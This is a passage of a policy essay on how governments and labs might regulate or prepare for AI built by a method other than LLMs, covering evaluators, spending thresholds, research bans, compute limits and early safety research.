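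Evaluators inside companies may be the part of this plan that best survives a change of method. They would have about the same access as employees, so they could notice a company training something unusual before anybody had written a test for it. But they would have to recognise that it mattered, which might be hard for people whose experience is mostly with LLMs.

The speed limit would help if LLMs find the next method themselves, because it would slow their research. It would help much less in Byrnes's scenario, where 15 people could build superintelligence in two years without delegating any research to AI.

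Amodei's plan is still an outline, but Anthropic has started to follow parts of it. The company is working with embedded evaluators and has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. It already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit, according to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). These are voluntary steps by one company, which could drop them.

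The SAFE AI Act, a draft US bill, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reports that in early December 2026 it was only a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, those measures would start around the end of 2028, later than the AI Futures Project's central forecast for an AI that can replace a lab's programmers.

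The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed every AI law. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but adds that liability isn't enough on its own. Liability rules don't need to define the method, because a court looks at the harm and who was at fault. But liability mainly deters people who have something to lose. A group with $10 million can't pay for $10 billion of damage, and there may be nobody left to sue after a large enough catastrophe.

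### Rules based on size and spending

A rule could instead apply to any company above a certain size. If OpenAI replaced its LLMs with something else next year, it would still be a very large company, so regulators could keep inspecting it.

Existing and proposed rules consider both a company's size and its compute, so they are likely to miss newcomers, possibly including the companies trying hardest to replace LLMs. California's strictest duties depend on training compute and revenue, and the California bill to cap research computing would apply only to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and have also trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP. LeCun's and Silver's companies have each raised a little more than $1 billion, so each would have to spend nearly all of it in one year to meet the spending test. Sutskever's SSI has enough money to meet that test, but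 the bill wouldn't apply if SSI's method needed little compute.

Lawmakers could fix much of this by removing the compute condition and lowering the spending threshold to, say, $100 million a year. They would then need a good definition of AI research, or the rule would cover many firms that only adapt existing models.

No plausible spending threshold would cover the group Byrnes worries about. It would spend $9 million on thirty person-years of work at $300,000 each, and about $42,000 on renting ten H100s for 58 days at $3 an hour each. Thousands of ordinary software companies spend more than that. But if Greenblatt is right that the first versions of a new method will need very large clusters, a size rule will probably cover their developers, and governments will have some time before smaller groups catch up.

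### Limits on research itself

To stop a small group with few chips, a government would have to restrict the research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty drafted by MIRI, would prohibit research into better AI algorithms and limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. According to Forethought, the draft describes banning research as "controversial and normally a bad idea" but necessary, because the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. Without the ban, a fixed compute limit would allow more capable models over time.

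Forethought thinks this reasoning overstates the need for a ban. Much of the past gain in efficiency came from methods such as the transformer, whose advantage grew as developers used more compute. Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months while compute was growing, but would have doubled about every 13 months if every training run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Over four years, efficiency would grow about 116-fold at the first rate and about 13-fold at the second. A strict limit on training runs would therefore stay effective for longer than the usual figures suggest, even if research continued.

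The same argument counts against plans that restrict algorithms while compute keeps growing. One of them, *AI 2040*, would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. In Forethought's figures, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew about 2.2-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. If some undiscovered method gained on today's methods at the same rate, its advantage would grow about 100-fold by 2035, and it would be very hard to keep people from finding it. Forethought calls the history of such methods moderate evidence that limits on algorithms won't work without limits on compute.

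This analysis mostly concerns pretraining loss, and Forethought says the evidence about RL is much less clear. It also leaves open what to do about a method that works well on very little compute. Byrnes's estimate of 2×10²² FLOP is one-fiftieth of the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. If he is right, the limit on training runs wouldn't stop anyone from building a brain-like AI, and the treaty would depend on its ban on research.

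That ban would be extremely hard to enforce outside large companies. Byrnes expects the next method to come from openly published work on toy models, which may need only a single chip. Inspectors would have to watch what people think and write about, since the equipment would look like any other computer. They would also have to decide when a study of the brain's cortex stops being neuroscience and becomes AI research. Byrnes thinks such regulation is so unlikely that it isn't worth discussing, even if it would be a good idea.

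American free-speech law is another obstacle. Byrnes points to the failure of US export restrictions on an encryption algorithm. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software much like a weapon, so people needed a licence to send it abroad. Protesters printed a short encryption program on T-shirts to show how hopeless the restrictions were. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued for the right to publish it. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that such source code was protected speech. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules in 2000.

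A court might treat an algorithm for superintelligence differently if the government could show that publishing it would be catastrophic. But the encryption case suggests that a restriction would be hard to defend while the danger was still speculative. The restriction would have to begin then, because by the time the method had clearly worked, copies of the paper would have spread widely.

Governments have a better chance of limiting research inside the large labs. Larsen and colleagues want limits on better pretraining algorithms as well as on pretraining itself. Evaluators who already work in a lab could check what experiments it runs. These limits would slow improvements to LLMs and to any successor a large lab was developing. They would also leave people outside those labs with less competition.

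### Preparing before the method works

Byrnes puts more hope in safety research that starts before the new method works. He wants researchers to solve the main technical problems and decide how to test a brain-like AI safely while the method still seems irrelevant. If superintelligence comes within two years of the method's first impressive result, researchers won't have time to do this work if they start after that result.

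Secrecy could gain some time, because other groups would race to build their own AI if they learned how the first one worked. But it would also keep outsiders from studying the AI's risks or helping to make it safe. A group with a long lead could use part of it for careful testing, though Byrnes expects this to add months at best.

He also doubts that the new AI could do much of the safety work. He thinks that by the time it was able to help, people would need only a little more trial and error to reach superintelligence, while making it safe would still take difficult new ideas. Today's LLMs could help earlier, which he welcomes, but he expects them to remain ordinary research tools. The recent mathematical results make that expectation look too pessimistic, although a safety proposal is much harder to check than a proof.

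Byrnes argues that researchers can start working on the safety of an algorithm nobody has found yet if it will resemble the brain's, because they can study the brain now. Christiano's old argument about unknown designs also supports starting early. If there is a one-in-four chance that the next method will be brain-like, research on brain-like AI is at least a quarter as valuable now as it would be if this were certain. That reduction is large but reasonable to accept in a field where few people work on anything except LLMs.

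The bigger objection to such work is that it could hasten brain-like AI, because somebody who figures out how the cortex learns in order to make that AI safe also learns a good deal about how to build it. Byrnes himself hopes that attempts to understand the cortex's algorithm keep failing until there is a better safety plan. Researchers can reduce the risk by focusing on what the AI would want and how to test it, and by being careful about what they publish.

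Other preparations don't require anyone to guess what the new method will be. Better computer security and faster vaccine production would help against misuse of almost any AI. Christiano has suggested that safe AI systems could also use up the opportunities a dangerous one would need, for instance by securing computers before it could break into them. Byrnes doubts this would be enough, because a far more capable AI would find opportunities that weaker systems had missed. His objection is a good reason not to rely on defences alone against superintelligence, but defences would still be worth having if the new method improved more slowly than he expects.

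Public campaigns can also leave people unprepared if they treat LLMs as the only danger. Byrnes warns that such campaigns may help researchers who are trying to replace LLMs. He relies mostly on his own impression of how those researchers describe their work, and he doesn't show that any campaign has helped them raise money or avoid regulation. But the risk is easy to reduce. Campaigners can oppose building superintelligence by any method until someone knows how to make it safe, and they can ask researchers who promise a safer alternative to LLMs what would keep it under control if it worked.
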